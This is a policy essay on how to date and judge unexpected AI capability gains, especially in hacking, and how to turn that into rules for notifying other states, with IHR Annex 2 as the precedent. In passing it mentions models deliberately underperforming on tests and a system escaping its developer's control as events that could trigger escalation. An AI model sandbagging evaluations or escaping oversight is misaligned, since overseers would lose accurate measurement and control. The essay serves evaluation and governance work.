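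A national estimate could provide a baseline, but a state that declares surprise against it gives information away. When President Truman announced the Soviet nuclear test on September 23, 1949, he also revealed that the US could detect one, which Moscow had not known. According to History News Network, the White House wanted to get ahead of a triumphant Soviet announcement. Truman did not say how the US had found out or even when the test took place, but Stalin could infer from the announcement alone that hiding future tests would be difficult.

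A government that declared itself surprised by a rival's AI model would reveal roughly how capable it had thought the rival was, and so how well the rival's secrets were holding. If the model was unreleased, the declaration would also reveal that the government had a source. The rival could even use the reaction to judge which of its other projects remained unknown.

Governments also have reasons to misstate how surprised they are. An intelligence chief may deny being surprised to protect the agency, as Hillenkoetter did, while an official who wants a larger budget or tighter export controls may exaggerate the surprise. Outsiders can check either claim only if the government recorded its estimate beforehand and publishes that record, which it would rarely be willing to do.

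A public baseline for each country's lag would be better for most purposes. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months from 2023 to 2025 and never by less than 4. A new Chinese model only one month behind would be outside that range, and a US official could say so without disclosing any secret estimate. R1 passed the score of OpenAI's o1-mini a little over four months after o1-mini's release, so the 4-month minimum may come from R1 itself. A range fitted before R1 could well have had a higher minimum, and this method would then have flagged R1 too.

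The government can still keep its own estimate privately, with a date and a range, and score it after each release. About six weeks after R1, Lim (2025), in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S*, reported the think tank CSIS's view that the US could not realistically expect a lead of more than a year or two. That is too loose to be a useful baseline, because a Chinese model could arrive 20 months before the two-year limit and still be consistent with it. An estimate of 7 months, with a 90% range of 4 to 12, would have let the government learn something from V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and every model since.

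Britain and the US tested Kimi K3 together, so both had the same result to compare with their expectations. Extending this to China would be harder because their institutes tested the closed US models with some safeguards switched off, which required the companies' cooperation. China could download K3 and repeat the tests on it, but it would have to trust the reported results for the US models.

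## Dating a capability that was found only after release

Comparing a gain with a forecast, a trend or an estimate of a rival requires a date for the gain, and a capability may not have a clear one. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stop changing when training ends. But people keep finding better prompts, tools and methods of fine-tuning (further training on a small, selected set of data), and they can spend more on each run. A model that failed a test in spring may pass it in autumn. Dating the capability from the end of training instead of the autumn test can change the size of a surprise by most of a year.

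### Four dates for one capability

If a law gives a developer 72 hours to tell its government about a dangerous new capability, that period could start on any of four dates.

| Starting date | What people know by then | Effect of a 72-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | Perhaps nothing, because nobody has run the test | The deadline can pass before anyone could meet it |
| First internal success | The developer knows | Other states can hear before the public does |
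| First public demonstration | Everyone knows | The notice adds little to the news |
| First independent replication | Outsiders have confirmed it | The notice is reliable but may come weeks late |

The date of the first internal success is usually the best one to use for a duty measured in hours or days, but the developer controls when that success happens. A developer that never runs a dangerous test will have no first success to date, and if it does run the test, it could dismiss a single pass as luck. If an outsider finds the capability first, the developer may learn of it from the news.

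For Claude Mythos Preview, these dates were weeks apart. Anthropic's staff had an early version six weeks before the April 2026 announcement, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its tests after the announcement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

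Another possible date for a capability is when the model became generally available. *How good is Mythos?* (2026) points out that models on trend lines are usually dated from the day anyone can use them, but Mythos Preview is dated from its announcement. The essay put the model one to two months ahead of the public trend in general ability. The model still wasn't generally available four weeks after the announcement, so dating it like the others would have shrunk that lead and might have removed it.

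Other governments may care most about when people can use the capability without the developer's permission. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes from the British and American tests of Kimi K3, published on July 23, that autonomous attacks on weakly defended company networks are no longer confined to a few closed models. K3 was much less reliable than the best closed models, but anyone can download its weights, so nobody can withdraw them.

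### Early estimates of late gains

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared improvements made after a model's initial training by converting them into a common unit:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is the amount that would have produced the improved score without the enhancement. For example, Toolformer was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. On those tests, the tools were therefore equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute.

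| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding that makes the model an agent | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

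Most of the enhancements studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals about 9 months of progress and a 20-fold gain about 16 months.

These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had limited confidence in any single estimate. The gains also apply only to particular tasks, while more training compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything. For example, a calculator might be worth 16 months of progress in arithmetic but none in biology.

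### Larger budgets for each run

Recent measurements focus on the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write during one attempt. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular gave older and newer models much larger budgets than testers normally allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An average run with the larger budget cost about $10, so many people outside the big companies could afford to discover such a gain.

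The effect was at least as large on simulated networks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, average steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. In AISI's April evaluation, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens. The tenfold budget added about 6 steps, three-quarters as many as 18 months of new models had added at the smaller budget.

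More attempts also revealed more capability. The best run by any model in that study, including Opus 4.6, completed 22 steps. *How good is Mythos?* reports that by May, Opus 4.6's best attempt had reached 28.

A larger token budget can change a time horizon even more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that the length of hacking task the best models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. That is 2.8 doublings, which would take about 13 months at AISI's earlier estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months. The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in AISI's set was 12 hours long and only six were 8 hours or longer.

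Fixed token budgets penalise long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure even for a model that could complete the task with a larger budget.

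Extra computing raises scores more in some subjects than in others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, allowing 10 to 1,000 times the usual amount of computing. Scores on hacking, mathematics and several other subjects kept rising well past the usual limits. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model's score levelled off within the model's usual limit. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. In the hacking tests, the model was also told when it had succeeded, which makes long searches easier.

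Newer models generally gained more from large token budgets than older ones did, so the next gain found after release may be larger than past ones. AISI's trend for the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

Changes to a model's scaffold or weights can matter as much as its budget. An experimental scaffold more than doubled the speedup that Opus 4.6 achieved on one of Anthropic's programming tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for an earlier checkpoint. That difference is 1.4 standard errors, so it could be chance. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that the earlier one had not. Both checkpoints have the same model name, so a record of the name alone would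 not show the change.

### Vulnerability discovery

Testers can say when a model first completed a simulated attack, because the attack has a definite end. It is harder to date when a model became able to find flaws in real software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to its partners in Project Glasswing in early April, which suggests that the ability to find such flaws appeared that month.

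But the surge could have had other causes. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, which paid for far more searching. The announcement also drew attention to old code. If partners had searched 3.6 times as much with tools no better than before, and the flaws had not become harder to find, the extra searching alone would explain a 262% increase.

The startup AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding software flaws, argued that much of the ability was older and widely available. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the function containing a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had showcased. All eight recognised the flaw, including the smallest, which used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one of the eight worked out the full chain of errors in a subtler,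 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

A commenter in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated? Yes and no* objected that recognising a flaw in a selected function is much easier than finding it among hundreds of thousands of files, and that AISLE had given the models hints. Fort had acknowledged that the experiment did not test discovery from start to finish.

In a follow-up test that exposed a more serious weakness, Fort gave six models both the flawed FreeBSD function and the repaired one, three times each. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. If one function in 1,000 had a serious flaw and a model wrongly flagged two-thirds of the others, it would produce about 670 false alarms for each real flaw it found. Ordinary safe code might cause fewer false alarms than code that closely resembles a known flaw, but people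 or other software would still have to do a lot of checking to pick out the real flaws.

AISLE's better evidence is its record on real software. Its full system uses several companies' models and had been running since mid-2025. By April it had found more than 180 confirmed flaws, including a critical one in the encryption library OpenSSL. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that it found three more in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning. AISLE has an obvious interest in this argument, but outside maintainers confirmed the flaws. So AI systems could find serious flaws in well-tested software before Mythos Preview.

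### The case of curl

The data-transfer program curl provides a longer record. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that in March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos, security reports began arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share that proved to be real vulnerabilities rose to 15% or 16%. More people searching would probably not have raised that share by itself. The rise suggests better tools, though curl also changed where it accepted reports that month, which may have affected who sent them.

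On May 6, curl received the results of a Mythos scan. Stenberg writes, on the same blog as *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), that the scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities and that curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than those tools, and called the excitement mostly marketing.

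Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos could find. Later events make that doubtful, because there was plenty left to find.

| Date in 2026 | Result for curl |
|---|---|
| May | The first Mythos scan finds one confirmed vulnerability |
| June | A release fixes 18, one of them 25 years old |
| October | A release fixes 22, including the first of high severity since 2023 |
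| November | Anthropic's scanning service reports 45, of which curl confirms 5 |

SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* attributes the June fixes to a community effort that followed the Mythos scan. AISLE, which found 6 of the 18, says Stenberg's post about the scan prompted the wave of research. Stenberg announced the October fixes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). The total for the year had reached 81 by the time Stenberg published *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

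Most of these flaws were probably in the code when Mythos scanned it. Someone else ran the scan for curl, and Stenberg doesn't say how much computing it used, so the result is weak evidence about the most Mythos could have found. The episode also shows how attention can lead to discoveries, since a post that played down the model apparently prompted others to search harder.

A controlled test could separate the effect of a more capable model from the effect of a larger budget. The tester would run an old model and a new one on a copy of the code from before the surge, each once with a small budget and once with a large one. The numbers below are invented.

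| Confirmed flaws found | Old budget | New budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4 | 10 |
| New model | 6 | 16 |

The larger budget alone raises the number of flaws found by 6, and the new model alone raises it by 2. Together they raise it by 12, so 4 come from the new model's better use of the larger budget. The number of people searching is the same in all four cells, so attention can't explain the differences. Neither model's training data should include the fixes, and neither model should be able to look them up.

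Until someone publishes such a test, the best reading is that the ability to find flaws had been improving since at least 2025, while the spending and attention rose sharply in April and May. Mythos Preview may still have been better at finding flaws, but the surge doesn't show by how much. A date in early 2026 is much easier to defend for the ability to write working exploits, where the cyber index put the model about 7 months ahead of trend.

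### Finding the crossing interval

When a capability has no exact date, an official can still give a crossing interval, the span between the last credible test that a model failed and the first that it passed. The procedure has five steps:

1. Define the capability as a test, with a required success rate and a maximum cost.
2. Record the last credible failure, including the exact version of the model, its tools and its budget.
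3. Record the first success in the same way.
4. Rerun stored older models with the method that succeeded.
5. Report the date of the weights separately from the date of the system, meaning the model together with its tools and budget.

The maximum cost matters because a large enough budget might make almost any model pass eventually. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten runs cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $50. If a capability cost $10,000 per success in March and $50 in September, its cost fell below a $1,000 limit between those months, even if the capability was possible all along.

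A failure is credible only if the model had a fair chance to succeed. A model with a true success rate of 30% will fail five attempts in a row 17% of the time, but ten in a row only 3% of the time. The tested model's score should also have stopped rising before the budget ran out. A failure counts for less if there are signs that the model deliberately underperformed.

By these standards, the crossing interval for The Last Ones is uncertain. Opus 4.6, released in February, failed to finish in ten attempts, and Mythos Preview finished in April. But Opus 4.6 came within four steps of finishing, and AISI found that models were still making progress as their budgets approached 100 million tokens. Even if Opus 4.6 had a 10% chance of finishing on each attempt, it would fail all ten about 35% of the time. The February weights might be able to finish with more tokens or a better scaffold.

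Rerunning old models with a new method can show when a capability first appeared, but the method must not include the answer. AISLE's models had an easier task than Mythos because somebody had already picked out the faulty function for them. These tests also need control cases, such as repaired code, to catch a model that reports a flaw everywhere. Developers have to keep the old weights and testing software, because a closed model may no longer be available when someone wants to rerun it.

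### A model that passes eight months after release

Suppose a developer releases a model in January. In March it fails a simulated attack in all ten attempts, but in September it passes with better tools. Testers then run two retrospective tests, one with an older model and one with a version of the tools that had been available since June.

| Model | Tools | Successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
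| January model | March | 0 |
| January model | September | 6 |
| Previous July's model | September | 0 |
| January model | June | 4 |

Before the retrospective tests, the crossing interval for the system was March to September. The success with June's tools narrows it to March to June. The interval for the weights is the previous July to January, because the January model can pass with the right tools and the July model apparently can't.

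How surprising the result is depends on which event the forecast was about. If forecasters had expected a system to pass in December, the public demonstration came 3 months early, and such a system had become possible 6 to 9 months early. Counting from the release of the weights in January would give 11 months, but nobody had predicted when a model that might later pass with better tools would be released.

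A 72-hour notification deadline should run from the September success, because nobody knew about the capability before then. The earlier dates still matter to other governments, because if the January model's weights are public, anyone with the right tools could have carried out the attack since June.

### Safety margins for later elicitation

Testers can't wait for every future tool, so developers can act before a model reaches the dangerous level. Davidson and colleagues called this a safety buffer. A simple version is

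warning level = dangerous level / largest plausible late gain

Suppose a government considers a model dangerous if it can reliably complete 20-hour hacking tasks. If testers use 2.5 million tokens per task, and better elicitation could raise the measured time horizon sevenfold, precautions should begin when that horizon reaches about 3 hours. If they use 50 million tokens per task and expect only a further doubling, precautions should begin at 10 hours.

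At AISI's rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, a sevenfold margin brings the precautions forward by 13 months, compared with less than 5 for a twofold margin. Testing with a larger budget will usually cost less than restricting a model for an extra 8 months, especially when a run costs tens of dollars.

The margin should also depend on the subject and on how the developer releases the model. Medical advice may need little allowance for larger token budgets, though tools and fine-tuning could still improve it. Hacking needs a much larger allowance. Open weights need the largest margin, because outsiders can fine-tune them and the developer can't add safeguards to copies already downloaded. Past gains are only a starting point, since newer models have tended to benefit more from extra compute.

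The margin a developer allows for gains after release is a kind of forecast. If the developer allowed for a sevenfold gain and a new scaffold brings a fourfold one, the model has become more dangerous, but the gain was not unexpected. A tenfold gain would be unexpected, even if the model had been public for a year.

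## Turning a baseline into a rule for notifying other states

A government that knows how surprising a gain is, and roughly when it happened, still has to decide whether to tell other states. If officials decide case by case, they can put off an awkward message indefinitely. A rule fixes in advance which results require a message.

An absolute threshold requires notice when a model reaches a fixed level of dangerous capability, even if everyone expected it, while a relative trigger requires notice when a gain exceeds a baseline by a stated amount, even if the model is harmless.

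| Event | Absolute threshold | Relative trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, in the month everyone had forecast | Notice | No notice |
| A model is 8 months ahead of trend at hacking, but still below the danger level | No notice | Notice |
| A model is 8 months ahead of trend at translating poetry | No notice | Notice |
| Many small, ordinary steps take a developer past the danger level | Notice | No notice |
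| A model has a dangerous ability that nobody thought to list | No notice | Notice only if a tracked index covers the ability |
| A tenth model passes the same danger level, on trend | Notice again | No notice |

### The case for a fixed level

The main reason to prefer an absolute threshold is that a biological weapon does the same harm whether or not forecasters expected it. Two governments can also apply an absolute threshold without agreeing on a forecast, and a company can't avoid triggering it by predicting a high score.

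Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, suggested six thresholds. They are the ability to:

- advise a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
- help a moderately resourced state programme build far more damaging weapons of that kind
- make professional persuasion much more cost-effective
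- greatly strengthen such a state's cyber operations
- greatly speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
- automate or greatly speed up AI research

Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of causing more than $100 billion. Each threshold also had to be clear enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For the first threshold, an AI model might have to take an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability, but no practical test could rule that ability out.

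Five of the six thresholds describe a change from what people can already do, so they also need a baseline, but it can stay fixed. Such a baseline can be hard to apply. For example, people disputed what caused the surge in reported software flaws in the spring of 2026.

Vague definitions are a wider problem for absolute thresholds. In a critique of a proposed US framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that even cyber and biological capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. It cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

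### The case for surprise

A relative trigger can give other states time to prepare. Suppose they expect hacking models to reach the danger level in 12 months, and a new model is 8 months ahead of trend. If progress continues at the usual pace from there, they have 4 months left. Under an absolute threshold, they would get no notice until the 4 months were over.

A surprise also shows that the forecasts behind other states' plans may be wrong, and it can draw attention to a danger that nobody had listed. But a relative trigger doesn't cover a danger that arrives when expected, and any dispute about whose expectations count becomes a dispute about whether the trigger has been met.

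If an agreement could include only one kind of rule, an absolute threshold would be better, because failing to report a weapon is worse than failing to report an unexpected gain. But an agreement can also include a rule for reporting unexpected gains, and the closest working precedent combines both kinds of rule.

### Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations are a binding agreement under which states report dangerous outbreaks and similar events to the World Health Organization (WHO). Annex 2 contains the test for what to report. As the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* explains, officials ask four questions about an event:

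1. Is its impact on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

Two positive answers require notification. A state has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify the WHO.

States skip the questions for four diseases: smallpox, wild polio, influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. In the copy of the annex published by the Bahrain Ministry of Health, a case of any of them "is unusual or unexpected and may have serious public health impact". The drafters thus answered two of the questions in advance so that nobody would have to argue about them during an outbreak.

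For other events, the regulations do suggest a baseline. *Detection of events of public health importance under the international health regulations* (MacDonald, Aavitsland and colleagues, 2011) quotes the requirement that countries be able to detect disease or death "above expected levels for the particular time and place". But Annex 2 gives no number for how far above those levels.

### How officials judged "unexpected"

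In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011) tested whether different officials would reach the same answers. They sent short descriptions of 10 fictitious events to the offices that 193 states had designated to communicate with the WHO, and 142 replied. These offices answered the four questions about each event and said whether a state should report it. Seven public health experts did the same independently. The researchers treated an answer as correct if at least five of the experts gave it.

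The experts thought states should report five of the ten events and need not report four. They couldn't agree on the remaining one, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease.

| Experts' view | Events | Offices that agreed (median) | Typical office's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 5 | 82% | 4 of 5 right |
| Don't report | 4 | 51% | 2 of 4 right |

The offices were therefore good at recognising events that needed a report, but did no better than a coin toss on those that didn't.

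In one case, a hospital bacterium called *Klebsiella pneumoniae* in one area had become resistant to every antibiotic. Most offices considered this serious, so the duty to report it depended on whether it was also unusual or unexpected. The offices disagreed about that, and so did the experts. Antibiotic resistance had been rising for years, so in one sense the event was expected, but an outbreak resistant to everything was still rare. Annex 2 didn't say which baseline to use. Deciding whether to compare an AI model with the trend or with its predecessor is the same problem.

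About 64% of offices also broke the two-answer rule at least once, usually by deciding not to report an event that met two criteria. The officials' judgement was apparently better than the rule. If the typical office had followed the rule strictly, it would have been right about only one of the four events that didn't need a report, and it would not have caught significantly more of the events that did.

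Ten short, invented descriptions can't show how states behave in a real outbreak, when they might lose trade by reporting it. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) used 175 real events instead. An investigator applied Annex 2 with only the information available at the time, and three experts judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The investigator would have reported 44 of the 46 events the experts judged to be of concern, but also 80 of the 129 others, so only about a third of the reports would have been warranted.

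The investigator and the experts agreed on whether an event was unusual or unexpected only 58% of the time, compared with 81% for international spread and 96% for travel and trade restrictions. Edelstein and colleagues suggested that anyone who wanted fewer false alarms should start by making "serious" and "unusual" more specific. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (2012), by Anema, Druyts and colleagues, surveyed 133 of the national offices, and half of them said that numerical thresholds for particular diseases would help.

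False alarms under Annex 2 are tolerable partly because states send few reports. According to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*, the WHO had posted 24 U.S.-reported events by December 2011, or about five a year.

The larger risk may be that a state sends nothing. Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit which found that the national offices were not yet a major source of early information, and they suspected barriers within countries. Anema and colleagues found that about 40% of the offices needed clearance from two or three people or departments before they could notify the WHO, and that officials worried about causing needless alarm or trade restrictions. A rule for AI would face barriers at least as great, since the event would often involve one of the country's most valuable companies.

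### Proposals and laws for AI

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed proposal for international notices about AI in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They considered 27 possible factors and kept eight criteria, including the severity of the harm, its spread across borders and whether anyone can reverse it. The criteria form a flowchart that leads to international escalation, an alert or no action. When they applied it to ten documented incidents, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action.

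Some events would lead to escalation before anyone had confirmed harm, including expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, the theft of a dangerous model's weights, and a system's escape from its developer's control. Developers are likely to see such events first but can't observe the harm that follows, so a rule that required confirmed harm would lead to escalation too late.

Gomez and colleagues considered making novelty a criterion but dropped it, because novelty alone doesn't justify escalation and other criteria partly cover it. Annex 2 is similar in that a surprising outbreak also needs a second positive answer. Under their framework, for harms that are always present at some level, a spike above a baseline or a sustained increase would count as a reportable event. But they warn that too few AI incidents are on record to establish reliable baselines, and that developers will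 set their own if nobody else does. The framework also applies to incidents, so a model that turns out to be far more capable than expected but has hurt nobody might never be assessed.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a reporting trigger based on a developer's own expectations instead of scores. Before release, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no serious threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, if a developer claimed that its model couldn't help people who lack security expertise to exploit software flaws, and a user then showed that it could, the developer would have to report it. A developer could limit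 what it had to report by making vague claims, so the agency would have to insist on specific ones.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a US government project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all mental work. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals (such as every quarter), whenever effective compute had grown by a set multiple, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. According to the paper, developers' policies had used multiples of 2, 4 and 6. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's example, these multiples would require a report about every 4, 7½ or 10 months.

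The regular report is useful because sending it doesn't depend on anyone judging that something important has happened, so a missing report is obvious. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the threshold for reporting an ability to be well below the one for pausing the project, which would give leaders time to act.

EU law can already require developers to give notice before a capability exists. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the AI Act's explanation of this rule. A developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks after a model meets a threshold for training compute, or after it becomes known that the model will. Developers plan their computing long before training ends, so they can usually give notice early. But a developer with a more efficient method could build an equally capable model without reaching the threshold.

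Three members of the US Congress are working on a bill that would go further. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced it on November 19. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the resulting SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft. The act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

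A limit on the speed of AI progress needs an agreed measure of speed, and even a doubling of the pace can take six to nine months to show up in test scores. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified capability level. This is easier to check, because a regulator would only have to find out whether such a model existed before the permitted date.

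| Measure | Trigger | Who receives the notice | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 2 | A listed disease, or two of four criteria | WHO | Law |
| EU AI Act | Compute threshold met, or known to be coming | EU AI Office | Law |
| SAFE AI Act | Limits on the growth of capabilities | US government | Discussion draft |
| Gomez and colleagues | Flowchart for AI incidents | Other governments | Proposal |
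| Ortega | An event that weakens the developer's safety argument | US government agency | Proposal |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Calendar, compute multiple or listed ability | Leaders of a US government project | Proposal |
| Karnofsky | Six dangerous abilities | Not specified, since the aim is to trigger precautions | Proposal |

Neither of the two laws requires a government to warn another about an unexpected gain in AI capability.

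### Counting the false alarms

A relative trigger will produce false alarms even if every test is fair. Suppose developers release 40 important models a year, and officials compare each with the trend on five indices. If the rule flags any score above the 97.5th percentile of the prediction, a model that is as capable as expected has a 2.5% chance of being flagged on each index.

false alarms = 40 models × 5 indices × 0.025 = 5 a year

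If the 200 comparisons are independent, the chance of a year with no false alarm is 0.6%. In practice, a model's scores on different indices tend to rise and fall together, so the five alarms would come from fewer models. The prediction ranges may also be too narrow, as forecasters' ranges often are. If 7.5% of ordinary scores land above the limit, there would be about 15 false alarms a year.

Officials can reduce this number in several ways, most of which make them miss more real surprises. In the table, a real surprise is a model whose true lead over the baseline is three times the standard deviation of the errors in the comparison.

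| Rule | False alarms a year | Real surprises caught |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison, 2.5% error rate | 5 | 85% |
| One comparison with a much higher bar | 0.13 | 41% |
| Two baselines must agree | 0.9 | 76% |
| A repeat test must agree | 0.13 | 72% |
| Minimum danger level | 0.5 | 85% of those above the level, none below |

Repeating the test is much better than raising the bar. If the errors in the two tests are independent, an ordinary model has to pass both by chance to cause a false alarm, which happens 200 × 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.125 times a year, or once every eight years. A real surprise has an 85% chance of passing each test and a 72% chance of passing both. A single test with a bar high enough to give equally few false alarms would catch only 41% of real surprises.

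The repeat test must use new tasks, or the same leaked or broken ones could mislead officials twice. Even with new tasks, a repeat test can't correct a trend line that is too low, because both scores are compared with that line. The number of false alarms would therefore be somewhat higher than 0.13.

Using two baselines helps less than two independent checks would, because both comparisons use the same score, and a lucky score will look high against either. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. The invented model that scored 160 was above the public trend but within its developer's forecast, so a rule that required a score to exceed both would not trigger a notification. The public trend and a panel of outside forecasters would make a better pair.

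A minimum danger level removes most comparisons. The table assumes that 20 of the 200 involve a dangerous ability and a model strong enough to matter. But officials hear nothing about surprising gains below the level, including some that would have been useful early warnings. They would not have been notified about DeepSeek's R1, which surprised Washington without being especially dangerous.

Suppose there are two real surprises a year. With a single comparison, officials would catch 1.7 of them on average and raise 5 false alarms, so about a quarter of their notices would be right. That is lower than the roughly one third that Edelstein and colleagues found for Annex 2. With a repeat test, about nine in ten would be right. Accuracy matters more for AI than for disease, because a false warning about one country's model could lead a rival to speed up its own programme.

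### A sample rule

The rule below is for hacking ability. Its numbers are illustrative, and the states that adopted it would have to negotiate their own.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The trend on an agreed hacking index, fitted to record-setting public models and fixed each January 1 |
| Margin | A score above the 97.5th percentile of the trend's prediction for that date |
| Minimum danger level | At least one complete run of an agreed simulated network attack in ten attempts |
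| Absolute threshold | At least five complete runs in ten, whatever the trend predicts, for the first such model from each country and its first with open weights |
| Evidence | Task-level results, an earlier model's score under the same conditions, and a repeat test on unpublished tasks |
| Clock | The developer tells its national testing institute within 72 hours of its first result that meets the rule. The institute has 14 days to repeat the test, and the state then has 24 hours to notify the others |
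| Reviewer | A panel of testers whom the participating states appoint in advance, with no ties to the developer |

A state must send notice if a model reaches the absolute threshold, or if it exceeds the margin and reaches the minimum danger level. If the institute hasn't finished testing after 14 days, the state still sends the notice but marks it "unconfirmed". Otherwise a state could easily avoid sending notice by delaying the test. The reviewers can confirm or withdraw a notice, but they can't block it, and no minister has to approve it.

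Ten attempts are enough to separate clear cases. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has about a 3% chance of reaching five successes in ten, while one that succeeds 70% of the time has a 95% chance. If someone finds the ability months after release, the notification period starts at the first success, and the notice gives the crossing interval. A company's forecast that it will soon reach the threshold doesn't start the notification period.

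Suppose the invented model's score of 160 is on the hacking index, the trend predicted 155, and the model failed all ten attempts at the simulated attack. With eight earlier record-setters and the scatter assumed earlier, the 97.5th percentile of the predicted scores is about 163. The model is below both this margin and the danger level, so the state sends no notification. If the model had scored 165 and completed the attack once, the developer would have had to tell the testing institute.

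Claude Mythos Preview is a much harder case. Its 3 successes in 10 attempts at the simulated attack met the minimum danger level but not the absolute threshold, which only the later checkpoint, with 6, would have met. Whether to notify other states therefore depends on the margin. If Epoch AI's hacking index had the same scatter as the invented index, the margin would be about 6 months, and Mythos Preview's 7-month lead would only just exceed it.

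But Epoch AI's estimate came nine weeks after Anthropic announced the model on April 7. If the notification period had started with the announcement, the US would have had to notify other states by April 25. The institute probably couldn't have confirmed the size of the lead by then, because the older tests were nearly saturated. Other states would have received an unconfirmed notice 18 days after the model became public knowledge. The task-level results would still have been useful, because they would have arrived almost seven weeks before Epoch AI's estimate.

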